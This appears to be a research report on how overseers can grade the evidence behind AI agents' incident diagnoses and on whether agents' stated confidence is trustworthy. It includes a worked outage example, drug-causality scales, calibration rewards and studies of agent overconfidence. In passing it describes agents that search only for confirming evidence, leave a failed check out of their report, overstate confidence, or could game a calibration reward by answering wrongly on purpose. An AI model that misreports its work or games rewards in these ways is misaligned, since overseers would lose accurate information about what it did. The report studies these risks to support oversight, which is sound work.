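The grader first needs a definite claim, such as "a memory leak in Tuesday's release caused Tuesday's outage". GRADE's four levels then need new meanings, because GRADE defines them by how close an estimate is to the true effect, and a diagnosis is usually just right or wrong. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) offers a useful alternative. It rejects GRADE for single findings in genetics because GRADE was made for bodies of clinical evidence, and instead defines levels by what would make an expert stop accepting a finding. For example, a medium finding needs independent support before anyone accepts it.

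For a diagnosis, a "high" rating could mean that an overseer should rely on the claim unless equally strong evidence contradicts it. "Moderate" could mean that the overseer should rely on it but make one more independent check. "Low" could mean that the claim is a lead worth testing, and "very low" that it is little better than a guess.

Evidence from logs and graphs alone would start at low, like an observational study, because other things were changing at the same time. Evidence from a deliberate test, such as undoing a change and watching what happens, would start at high. This is generous, since a single rollback has no random assignment and often no comparison group, so a grader could reasonably start it at moderate. A few observations should also start at high. If a program fails to save a file and the operating system reports a full disk at that moment, a comparison would add little,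 just as it would for a bowel perforation after a colonoscopy.

Risk of bias becomes mainly the risk that the agent searched only for confirmation. The grader can check whether each query could have returned a result that counted against the agent's hypothesis. If almost none of the queries could have, the grader lowers the evidence rating by one level. If the agent saw a contrary result and kept its claim unchanged, lowering the rating by two levels seems fair, given what Riddell and colleagues found about agents that fail to update.

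Evidence is indirect if it comes from a different system, software version or period than the one the claim is about. Evidence from a test copy of the live system is a common example. As in medicine, a difference shouldn't lower the grade by itself. The grader needs some reason to think the difference matters. For example, a test copy might get a hundredth of the live system's traffic when the suspected fault appears only under load.

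Inconsistency means that signals conflict and nobody has explained why. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), which applies language models to program analysis, keeps the strongest support for a claim and the strongest evidence against it as separate entries, which is a good way to record such conflicts. Strong evidence on both sides then looks different from weak evidence on both sides, whereas a single score might give both cases a middling value.

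Short observation windows and small numbers of events make evidence imprecise. Suppose a server crashes on about one restart in ten, and after a repair it restarts cleanly five times. If the repair did nothing, the chance of five clean restarts is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That chance falls below 5% only after 29 clean restarts. Many logs lack the data for such a calculation, but a grader can at least compare the time since the repair with how long the fault took to appear.

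Evidence can be missing from an agent's report because the agent left out a check it ran or never ran the check at all, much as publication bias leaves trials out of a medical review. A grader can find the omitted checks in the tool log, whereas a medical reviewer may find no trace of an unpublished trial. To identify checks the agent never ran, the grader needs a list of what a competent investigator would have looked at.

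Graders could also raise the rating of observational evidence that shows a very large effect or a dose-response gradient, for example if the busiest servers crashed first and the idle ones never did.

There are several ways to combine these judgments. GRADE subtracts a level for each serious problem. *ExecWeave* (2026), a system for tracing what agents do on a computer, gives a finding the grade of its weakest supporting link. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026), a framework for assessing software businesses, averages five properties of the evidence, then caps confidence at the level of agreement between repeated assessments. Averaging suits diagnosis poorly, because an exact timestamp shouldn't make up for a graph from the wrong server. The weakest-link rule suits a chain of inferences, but is too strict when separate lines of evidence lead to the same cause. Subtraction seems best, though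 the example below shows a problem with it.

### A memory leak at 90%

A ticket-booking site runs on twelve servers. At 14:00 its team installs a new release, but the installation fails on two servers, which keep the old version. At 16:10 servers begin to crash and customers see errors. At 16:40 an agent reports, with 90% confidence, that a memory leak in the new release caused the crashes. A memory leak is a fault that makes a program hold on to more and more memory until it crashes.

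The agent had found the installation time in the deployment log, and a graph showing that memory use on one server with the new release rose steadily from 14:05 until the crash. An incident report from eighteen months earlier described a leak in the site's image library, which the new release updates. The agent noted that one of the servers with the old version had also crashed, at 16:20, but did not explain this. It requested a heap profile, a breakdown of which parts of the program are using memory, but the request timed out and the agent's report doesn't mention it. The agent never looked at traffic, although tickets for a popular concert had gone on sale at 15:45.

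At 16:45 the team puts the old version back on the ten servers and restarts all twelve. Service returns at 16:55. During the evening an engineer collects the traffic figures and the memory graphs from the other servers. A grader rates the agent's claim before the rollback and again at 20:00.

| | At 16:40, before the rollback | At 20:00, after the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Observation only: low | Deliberate test: high |
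| Risk of bias | After the first graph, every query looked for a leak. Down to very low | Restarting the servers may have cleared some other fault. Down to moderate |
| Indirectness | The graph is from the right system and time. No change | The rollback removed the whole release, but the claim is about one fault in it. Down to low |
| Inconsistency | A server without the new release also crashed. Serious, but already at very low | Crashes elsewhere had tripled that server's traffic. No change |
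| Imprecision | Memory figures from one server. Serious, but already at very low | All ten servers had the same rise, and memory has stayed flat for three hours. No change |
| Missing checks | Traffic not checked, failed profile not reported. Serious, but already at very low | Traffic stayed high after service returned. No change |
| Certainty | Very low | Low |

The rollback worked, but it raises the certainty of the original claim by only one level. It is much better evidence for a weaker claim, that something in the new release caused the outage. Rolling back would also have fixed other faults the release might have had, such as a memory cache set too large. The weaker claim doesn't lose a level for indirectness, so its certainty is moderate. Weakening a claim in this way is one of Li's remedies for evidence that falls short.

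A grader at 17:30 should have taken off another level for imprecision, because the site had been up for only 35 minutes and the original fault had taken more than two hours to bring it down. That would have left the evidence for the leak claim rated very low and the evidence for the weaker claim rated low.

The team can also use the reasons in the right-hand column to decide what to do next. They could put the new release back on one server, send it a copy of the live traffic, and record a heap profile as the memory fills. If that server crashed again while the others stayed up, the restart could no longer explain the recovery. If the profile showed the image library holding the memory, the team would have direct evidence of the leak. Certainty in the agent's original claim could then be rated high.

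The left-hand column shows the problem with subtraction. The grader found four serious concerns, but the first had already brought the evidence to the lowest level. Someone who saw only "very low" could not tell whether one check would fix the problem or the investigation needed to start again, so the written reasons are probably more useful to an overseer than the grade.

### From average effects to one case

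The main objection to this approach is that GRADE rates average effects over many people, while a diagnosis is a causal claim about one case. Excellent evidence that memory leaks crash servers would not show that a leak crashed these servers on Tuesday. Many of GRADE's statistical methods, such as pooled estimates and funnel plots, also can't be applied to a single outage.

This objection is right about GRADE's procedures, and it is a good reason not to call the result a GRADE rating. It applies less to the questions behind GRADE's domains, since whether an investigator looked for contrary evidence matters as much for one case as for a thousand. But someone still has to show that people can turn such questions into a usable judgment about a single event. Medicine has tried to do this for suspected drug reactions.

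One of its tools is the Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. LiverTox, a US government reference on drug-induced liver injury, reprints its ten questions with instructions. An answer of "Do not know" always scores 0. The last two columns of the table apply the scale to the booking site, treating the new release as the drug. This application is again this report's own extension.

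| Question about the patient | Yes | No | Site at 16:40 | Site at 20:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it appear after the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the drug was stopped, or after an antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it reappear when the drug was given again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
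| Did it reappear with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Was the drug at toxic levels in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did its severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted similarly before to this or a similar drug? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 5 |

A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The rollback therefore moves the release from a possible cause to a probable one. If the crash returned when the release was redeployed, the score would rise to 7, and a thorough search that ruled out other causes would bring it to 9. Much the same checks follow from the GRADE-style reasons.

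However, the scale gives 1 point if the patient improves after stopping the drug and 0 if the patient doesn't, the same as if the drug had never been stopped. If the rollback hadn't helped the booking site, the score would have stayed at 4. An engineer would treat a failed rollback as strong evidence that the release wasn't the cause, and anyone who adapts the scale should do the same.

The other common tool has no points. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* describes six categories.

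| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing and response to withdrawal, no other explanation, a specific recognized event, and a repeat exposure if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable timing and response to withdrawal, and other causes unlikely |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another cause could explain the event, and information on withdrawal may be missing |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and other causes plausible |
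| Conditional | More data needed, or under examination |
| Unassessable | Information insufficient or contradictory, with no way to add to it or verify it |

Assessors usually start from "possible" or "probable", check whether its criteria fit, and move up or down a category if they don't. The booking site would again go from possible to probable. "Conditional" would also suit many agent reports. GRADE has no such category, so a grader at 16:40 has to rate the evidence very low even if the missing graphs will arrive in five minutes.

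Both tools rely heavily on what happens when the suspected cause is removed and then reintroduced. This test should work better for software than for patients. A team can put a bad release on a spare server as often as it likes, but deliberately re-exposing a patient to a drug is rarely ethical, as Uppsala Monitoring Centre notes. An agent that investigates an illness or a plane crash doesn't have the advantage that software offers.

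According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, no tool of this kind has been shown to estimate precisely and reliably how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction. The Centre expects standard categories to reduce disagreement between assessors, but not to prove a connection or remove uncertainty. Its *Clinical assessment* explains that the Centre evaluates several reports of the same reaction using different criteria, which the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965.

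Agreement between raters depends a lot on the setting. LiverTox cites a kappa of 0.64 to 0.71 when three of the Naranjo scale's authors rated 63 cases. In a later study of 225 suspected liver injuries, two reviewers using the Naranjo scale agreed on only 45% of cases (kappa 0.17). They agreed on 72% (kappa 0.71) with RUCAM, a tool made for liver injury. The Naranjo scale gives no special weight to factors that matter in liver injury, such as how long the injury took to appear. One general scale for every kind of agent diagnosis could fail in the same way, so outages, illnesses and accidents may each need their own scale.

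Raters agreed more with a newer general tool than that 0.17, but still not very well. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* reports a kappa of 0.43 for seven raters and 37 published cases, with kappas for pairs of raters ranging from 0.31 to 0.96.

Missing information is another problem. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*. For four of the scale's ten questions, the answer was "unknown" more than 85% of the time. A scale is of little use when the checks it relies on weren't made. An agent can at least run the missing queries soon afterward, if someone tells it which ones they are.

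### Acting on confidence and evidence together

An overseer with a stated confidence and an outside grade can face four situations.

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High stated confidence | Fix the cause and close the incident | Take cheap, reversible steps now, and make the missing checks before anything costly |
| Low stated confidence | Find out what the agent doubts before closing the incident | Keep service running by other means, and investigate further |

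The booking site at 16:40 is a case of high confidence and weak evidence. The overseer should still approve the rollback, because it takes ten minutes and the team can undo it. For the decisions that follow, the low grade is a reason not to spend a week rewriting the image library or tell customers that the team has found the cause. As with GRADE's separate recommendations, the right action depends on its consequences as well as the certainty of the evidence.

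Low confidence with strong evidence is the hardest combination to interpret. Suppose the agent that tested the configuration change in the online shop's checkout states only 40% confidence. It may be underconfident, or it may have noticed something the grader missed, such as a scheduled job that happened to stop and start at the same moments. The overseer should ask for the reason and check it, which is usually better than closing the incident or starting over.

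In the other two situations, the grade mostly confirms the agent's stated confidence. Grading is therefore worth the effort only if confidence and evidence often disagree, and if the evidence is the better guide when they do. A person or another model has to read the whole record while the site is down, and may make mistakes too. If the agent is well calibrated, an overseer in a hurry could often skip the grade.

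## The case for calibrating the agent or measuring its accuracy

Instead of grading an agent's evidence, overseers can try to make its stated confidence trustworthy, or they can ignore its self-reports and measure how often it is right. Researchers have tested both approaches far more than outside grading.

### Asking the agent how sure it is

An agent that has finished an investigation can, with little extra work, attach a numerical confidence to every claim in its answer, including claims about systems for which nobody has written grading rules. The overseer needs only the agent's text, which is useful because, as *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) points out, companies increasingly hide their models' internal probabilities.

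The simplest method is to ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 beside the answer. If the model's internal probabilities are available, the overseer can instead offer fixed labels, such as "very high", and read how much probability the model gives to each. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) compared these methods on four models that describe what goes on inside other models. On all four, the label scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than the written numbers did. The overseer can also ask a new question after the work is done. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a model receives the patient's chart and the agent's proposed diagnosis, and the confidence score is the probability it gives to that being the main diagnosis.

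*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. An overseer might therefore get a more accurate confidence estimate by pasting the diagnosis into a new conversation as someone else's.

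Supporters of stated confidence can also argue that a model has information about its own answer that no reader of the record could see, such as whether it recalled a fact or guessed. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some used the model's own internal activity, and others used a different model's activity on the same question. Over all questions, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage, but the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, which could have hidden an advantage. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

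Other results suggest that an outsider can judge a model's answers at least as well as the model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B learned to predict another model's correctness better than that model could predict its own. Hayes and colleagues trained a small outside model on graded answers from seven larger ones, and it predicted which of their answers were right with an AUROC of 0.863, against 0.610 for the larger models' stated confidence. Models therefore seem to have little, if any, private information about whether they are right. That information may matter even less in diagnosis, where much of the reasoning starts from logs that anyone can read.

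### Training the agent to state better numbers

Ordinary training on questions with known answers pays a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however sure it sounds, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated probability *q*:

reward if right = 1 − (1 − *q*)²
reward if wrong = 0 − *q*²

A model that states 90% confidence receives a reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. Suppose its answers to a certain kind of question are right with probability *p* and it states confidence *q*. Its average reward is 2*pq* − *q*², which is highest when *q* equals *p*. If the answers are right 60% of the time, stating 90% averages 0.27 and stating 60% averages 0.36. The highest average is *p*², so being right more often also increases the reward.

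The reward for correctness has to be large enough that a model can't score higher by failing on purpose. If the reward depended only on the squared error, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage this. If the squared error had three times the weight of correctness, a model with an even chance of being right would average −0.25 by trying its best and stating 50%, but could get 0 by failing on purpose. They prove that the squared error can safely have the weight that Damani and colleagues gave it, but no more.

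Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Ordinary training produced an accuracy of 63.0%, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The new reward produced almost the same accuracy (62.1%), but an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. Wang and colleagues used the same reward on a different model but found no such rise in AUROC.

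The new reward cut the average ECE from 0.46 to 0.21 on six unfamiliar sets of questions, but 0.21 is still high for anyone who wants to take a stated 90% literally. Most of the benefit came from the reward, since prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number lowered its ECE on the original task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Those models answered without using tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search for information, which their pilot study had found especially overconfident. With the reward from Damani and colleagues, one agent's accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Xuan and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent getting a reward of 0 for both right and wrong answers when it states 0% confidence. In theory the agent should still try, but with a 20% chance of being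 right, its average reward for trying is only 0.04.

Their remedy adds a bonus for every right answer, so even the least confident right answer gets a higher reward than any wrong one. The reward is 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²) for a right answer and −β₂*q*² for a wrong one. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the agent still does best by stating its true chance of being right. The table sets both weights to 1 for illustration.

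| Stated confidence | Right answer, Damani and colleagues | Right answer, Xuan and colleagues | Wrong answer, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 1.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | −1 |

With this reward, the same agent's accuracy rose slightly to 45.5%, and its ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303. Xuan and colleagues then tested three agents on 1,000 unfamiliar factual questions. The agents searched a stored copy of Wikipedia, as they had in training, and then the live web.

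| Model behind the agent | Search tool | ECE, ordinary training → new reward | AUROC, ordinary training → new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Stored Wikipedia | 0.610 → 0.192 | 0.702 → 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Live web | 0.213 → 0.175 | 0.659 → 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stored Wikipedia | 0.441 → 0.150 | 0.776 → 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Live web | 0.204 → 0.176 | 0.831 → 0.790 |
| Qwen3-4B | Stored Wikipedia | 0.287 → 0.106 | 0.874 → 0.929 |
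| Qwen3-4B | Live web | 0.140 → 0.034 | 0.825 → 0.765 |

The improvement in calibration carried over to live search for all three agents, but the improvement in ranking carried over for only one, and the other two became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The ordinary agents started with a much lower ECE on the live web, probably because better search results made them right far more often, bringing their accuracy closer to their high confidence.

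Xuan and colleagues also used the new reward to train an agent that solves mathematics problems by running code. Its ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on an easier test but stayed above 0.5 on two harder ones. All these agents were small and gave short answers that a computer could mark. An outage report is longer, and people may disagree about whether it is right.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained an agent on longer tasks, household chores in a text-based game, to state at every step how likely its whole attempt was to succeed. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this drop came from the agent learning that success was rare. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent also got better at recognizing early which tasks it would fail. It did not detectably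 improve at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task, although an agent trained on a second game improved slightly at this in its first few steps. An overseer could use such an agent to learn which outages are too hard for it, but not whether a particular investigation went wrong, which is what an outside grader looks for.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

An overseer who can't retrain the agent can still correct its stated probabilities. The usual method, Platt scaling, needs a set of past claims known to be right or wrong. It converts each stated probability *c* to log odds, ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)), multiplies by a number *a*, adds a number *b* and converts the result back to a probability. Logistic regression, a standard statistical fit, chooses the *a* and *b* that best match the known outcomes. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is −0.7, for example, a stated 90% becomes about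 60% and a stated 80% becomes about 50%.

After the correction, the claim at 90% still ranks above the claim at 80%. Every pair of claims keeps its order as long as *a* is positive, so AUROC stays the same. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves this by showing that every group of claims above a cut-off on the new scale is also the group above some cut-off on the old scale, so the correction can't create a better way of dividing the claims. When Hayes and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the confidence stated with 1,953 answers, ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.034, while AUROC stayed at 0.610.

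*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) concludes that, for models that call software tools, recalibration can change where an overseer should set a cut-off but not which confidence score is better. The rise in AUROC that Damani and colleagues report is therefore more impressive than their low ECE, because an overseer might have achieved much of the same calibration by rescaling the scores.

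### Measuring instead of asking

Another approach is to judge the agent only by its record on past cases with known causes, ignoring both its confidence and the reasons for its conclusion. Doctors trust blood tests on the same basis, without needing an explanation for each result.

But a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between claims. An overseer can compare claims without asking the agent for its confidence by measuring repeat-run consistency, which is how often the agent reaches the same conclusion when it repeats the whole investigation. If the agent blames the memory leak in four of five runs, the score is 80%. The overseer can compute this score without knowing the right answer, but needs a rule for deciding when two written diagnoses match. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI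 agents*, use software that measures how similar two diagnoses are in meaning. They score a case by the average similarity between its five diagnoses and take the final answer from the largest group of similar ones. If no two runs agree, the case goes to a clinician.

Semantic entropy, which Damani and colleagues credit to a 2023 paper by Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues, is a related measure. A researcher samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing. In the simplest version, the entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. It is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread across more groups.

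| How five answers divide | Share in the largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 3 and 2 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 60% | 0.95 |
| All different | 20% | 1.61 |

An overseer can repeat either the agent's final answer or its whole investigation. Sampling five final answers from one completed investigation takes fairly little compute, but it can't show that another run would have checked different logs. Running the whole investigation five times can show this, but it takes about five times the compute of a single run. Neither approach catches a mistake that the agent makes every time.

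Semantic entropy can also fail on hard problems. Hayes and colleagues computed it from answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model. It worked on easy questions with short answers but was close to chance on hard reasoning questions, even with more samples.

### Accepting only the top-scoring claims

A score can be useful without being accurate for every claim, because the overseer can accept only the highest-scoring claims and send the rest to a person. Any score can be used this way, including stated confidence. The team first decides what fraction of claims to accept, such as the top half. It scores past cases with known causes, finds the cut-off that separates the top half, and uses that same cut-off for new cases. It then checks how many of the accepted past claims were right.

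A good result could be partly luck, so the team needs a cautious estimate of the true accuracy. The Wilson lower bound, which Qiu and colleagues use for this purpose, is the lowest true accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the result. If *m* is the number of accepted claims and *p* is the share that were right, then:

bound = [*p* + *z*²/2*m* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + *z*²/4*m*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*m*)

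The number *z* sets how cautious the bound is, and it is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence. Suppose a team wants at least 95% of accepted claims to be right, and finds that 148 of 150 are. The bound is (0.9867 + 0.0090 − 0.0179) ÷ 1.0180, or about 96.1%, so the agent passes. If only 145 were right, the observed accuracy would still be above the target, at 96.7%, but the bound would be (0.9667 + 0.0090 − 0.0257) ÷ 1.0180, or about 93.3%, so the agent would fail. With 150 accepted claims, the agent can make at most three errors and still pass.

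Even an agent that makes no errors needs at least 52 accepted claims to pass. If the team accepts half of all claims, that means 104 past cases with known causes. A company with one serious outage a month would take almost nine years to collect them.

Trying many cut-offs and keeping the one that accepts the most claims would make the bound too optimistic, because the chosen cut-off may just have been lucky. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by fixing the fraction in advance. Shen searches over cut-offs but uses a different bound and applies a stricter test to account for the number tried. Shen tested eleven small models on two tasks, with 200 labeled questions per task. Only three of the 22 model-task combinations qualified for a 20% error limit, and none qualified for a 10% limit.

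The guarantee covers the accepted claims as a group. An agent could diagnose all 148 common faults correctly, get both rare ones wrong, and still pass. A bound of 96% is therefore of little use to an overseer who suspects that tonight's fault is a rare one.

### New kinds of case, and numbers without reasons

Calibration's main weakness is that it may not hold when the kind of case changes. Shen fitted a simpler form of rescaling to the confidence that Qwen2.5-7B stated on two sets of questions. After rescaling, a stated 90% should count as about 91% on school science questions, but only about 56% on questions designed around popular misconceptions. A correction fitted to last year's outages could be just as wrong after a company moves to a new database.

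One reply is to fit separate corrections for different kinds of case, as *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes for software changes, but that still requires enough past cases of each kind. A better reply is that Damani and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues both used training to improve calibration on unfamiliar questions, although the remaining errors were often large.

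Measured accuracy can also stop being reliable when the cases change. Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy among accepted liver-cancer cases fell as a harder type of cancer became more common. They recommend monitoring the error rate after launch and, if it rises, recalibrating or returning every case to clinicians. But a team can monitor the error rate only if it eventually learns the right answers, and for a novel diagnosis it may never learn them. A fault that has never happened before has no solved examples, and investigators may never agree on the cause of an accident.

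Supporters of measurement can reply that the agent should then have no authority to act alone. Shen treats a refusal to certify a model as a useful result. Withholding that authority is a sound policy for deciding what to automate, but it leaves the overseer with an uncertified diagnosis and no help in judging it. A software team could also break a test copy of its system in new ways and see whether the agent finds the cause, but doctors and accident investigators have fewer such options.

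Neither calibration nor measurement shows which checks the agent missed, even when the resulting number is accurate. Damani and colleagues partly address this by having their model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it gives a number. When they left the analysis out, ECE on the original task rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The analysis therefore improves calibration, but they did not test whether it identifies the real gaps in the evidence.

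A supporter of measurement could answer that an overseer deciding whether to approve a ten-minute rollback needs an error rate more than an explanation. Explanations can also mislead, since a persuasive one may have little to do with whether the diagnosis is right. This argument seems fair when the agent handles many similar cases and the team later learns which diagnoses were right. When a diagnosis is unusual or the next step would take a lot of time or money, the overseer will probably want to know what to check first, and an error rate can't provide that.

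## Whether stated confidence separates right conclusions from wrong ones

Research on stated confidence began with models that answered single questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that a language model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that when models are trained to follow instructions, their stated confidence is better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their answers internally. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that stated confidence still tends to be too high, possibly because models imitate how people express certainty. Models now also work as agents over dozens of steps, and an early mistake can carry through to the conclusion, so researchers have begun to test confidence in whole tasks as well as in single answers.

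### Estimates before, during and after a software repair

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave 100 software repairs to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, a repair required changing 107 lines across four files. It succeeded if the software then passed its tests. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. During the work, it saw the record of the steps taken so far at the 25%, 50% and 75% points. Afterwards, it saw the finished change and could explore the new code, but it did not see the test results.

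| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| ECE before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after the work, looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
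| AUROC after the work, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After the work, all three models overestimated their success rate by at least 34 percentage points. Most of Gemini's estimates were close to 100%, whether or not the repair had worked.

The confidence estimates separated successful repairs from failed ones hardly better than chance. The AUROCs are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, and Gemini succeeded on only 22. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC of 0.58 runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so the estimates may have had modest value for ranking repairs.

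All three models' estimates distinguished successful repairs from failed ones slightly better when made before the work than after it, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In one case, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting that it could not look up. After seeing a plausible change, the reviewing copy raised the estimate to 82%, but the repair failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a coherent solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. A well-written diagnosis could affect an overseer in the same way.

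Claude's confidence usually fell as it worked on a repair. Its average estimate of the chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The drop was similar for repairs that succeeded and those that failed, though slightly larger for the successful ones.

The researchers also prompted a reviewer to look for bugs, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving an estimate. In one repair, an ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a one-line change because it matched the code around it. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another function would drop the new field from the output and gave 25%, and the repair did fail. Looking for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

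This prompt lowered ECE for all three models, but any general drop in confidence will lower ECE when most repairs fail. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successful repairs and 12 for failed ones, so the prompt did not help to tell them apart. Platt scaling, the correction that an overseer can fit to past cases, improved GPT's calibration far more, cutting the ECE of its ordinary estimates from 0.42 to 0.01. But the corrected estimates have an AUROC of only 0.58, so they can differ little from the overall success rate of 35%, whether a repair succeeds or fails.

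The prompt may have helped the other two models distinguish failed repairs from successful ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed repairs and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither model's difference between the two was statistically significant, but the result is mildly encouraging for outside grading, since a grader also has to look for what an investigation got wrong.

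The three models often made the same mistakes. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the models agreed on 87% of the tasks before starting work, but were right on only 13% of those. Gemini's early estimates averaged 99%, so almost all of these agreements must have been predictions of success. An overseer who took the models' shared confidence as confirmation would usually have been wrong. With the bug-hunting prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

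### Confidence during a long search

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, got a much better result from agents that searched the web. They tested five open-weight models on 646 difficult research and expert questions from three sets, with eight attempts per question. An agent could make up to 80 searches and page visits, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

| | Halfway through | At the end |
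|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 77% | 65% |
| Attempts that ended in a right answer | 31% | 31% |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Average AUROC | 0.60 | 0.85 |

By the end, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.92 for every combination of model and question set. Calibration was still poor. At both points, the ECE equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the agents were overconfident in nearly every band.

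Discrimination improved very late, with the average AUROC still below 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. In one example, the agent had to identify a school headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters whose students won Nobel prizes, and finally combined the clues. Its early confidence of 70% applied to a line of search it soon abandoned.

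On the hardest set of web questions, the agent changed its answer at least once in 87% of attempts, and the average was more than eight changes. Before the last change, its confidence had almost no correlation with whether the final answer was right. Over the next five steps, the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5. An agent investigating an outage may also drop the first cause it suspects, so an overseer shouldn't stop or redirect an investigation just because the agent sounds unsure halfway through.

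Early confidence was more useful on a command-line test, where three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that commands leave lasting changes, which make it harder for an agent to start again in another direction. But Lin and colleagues ran four models for up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also found that averaging over a whole run could hide overconfidence that appeared only near the end.

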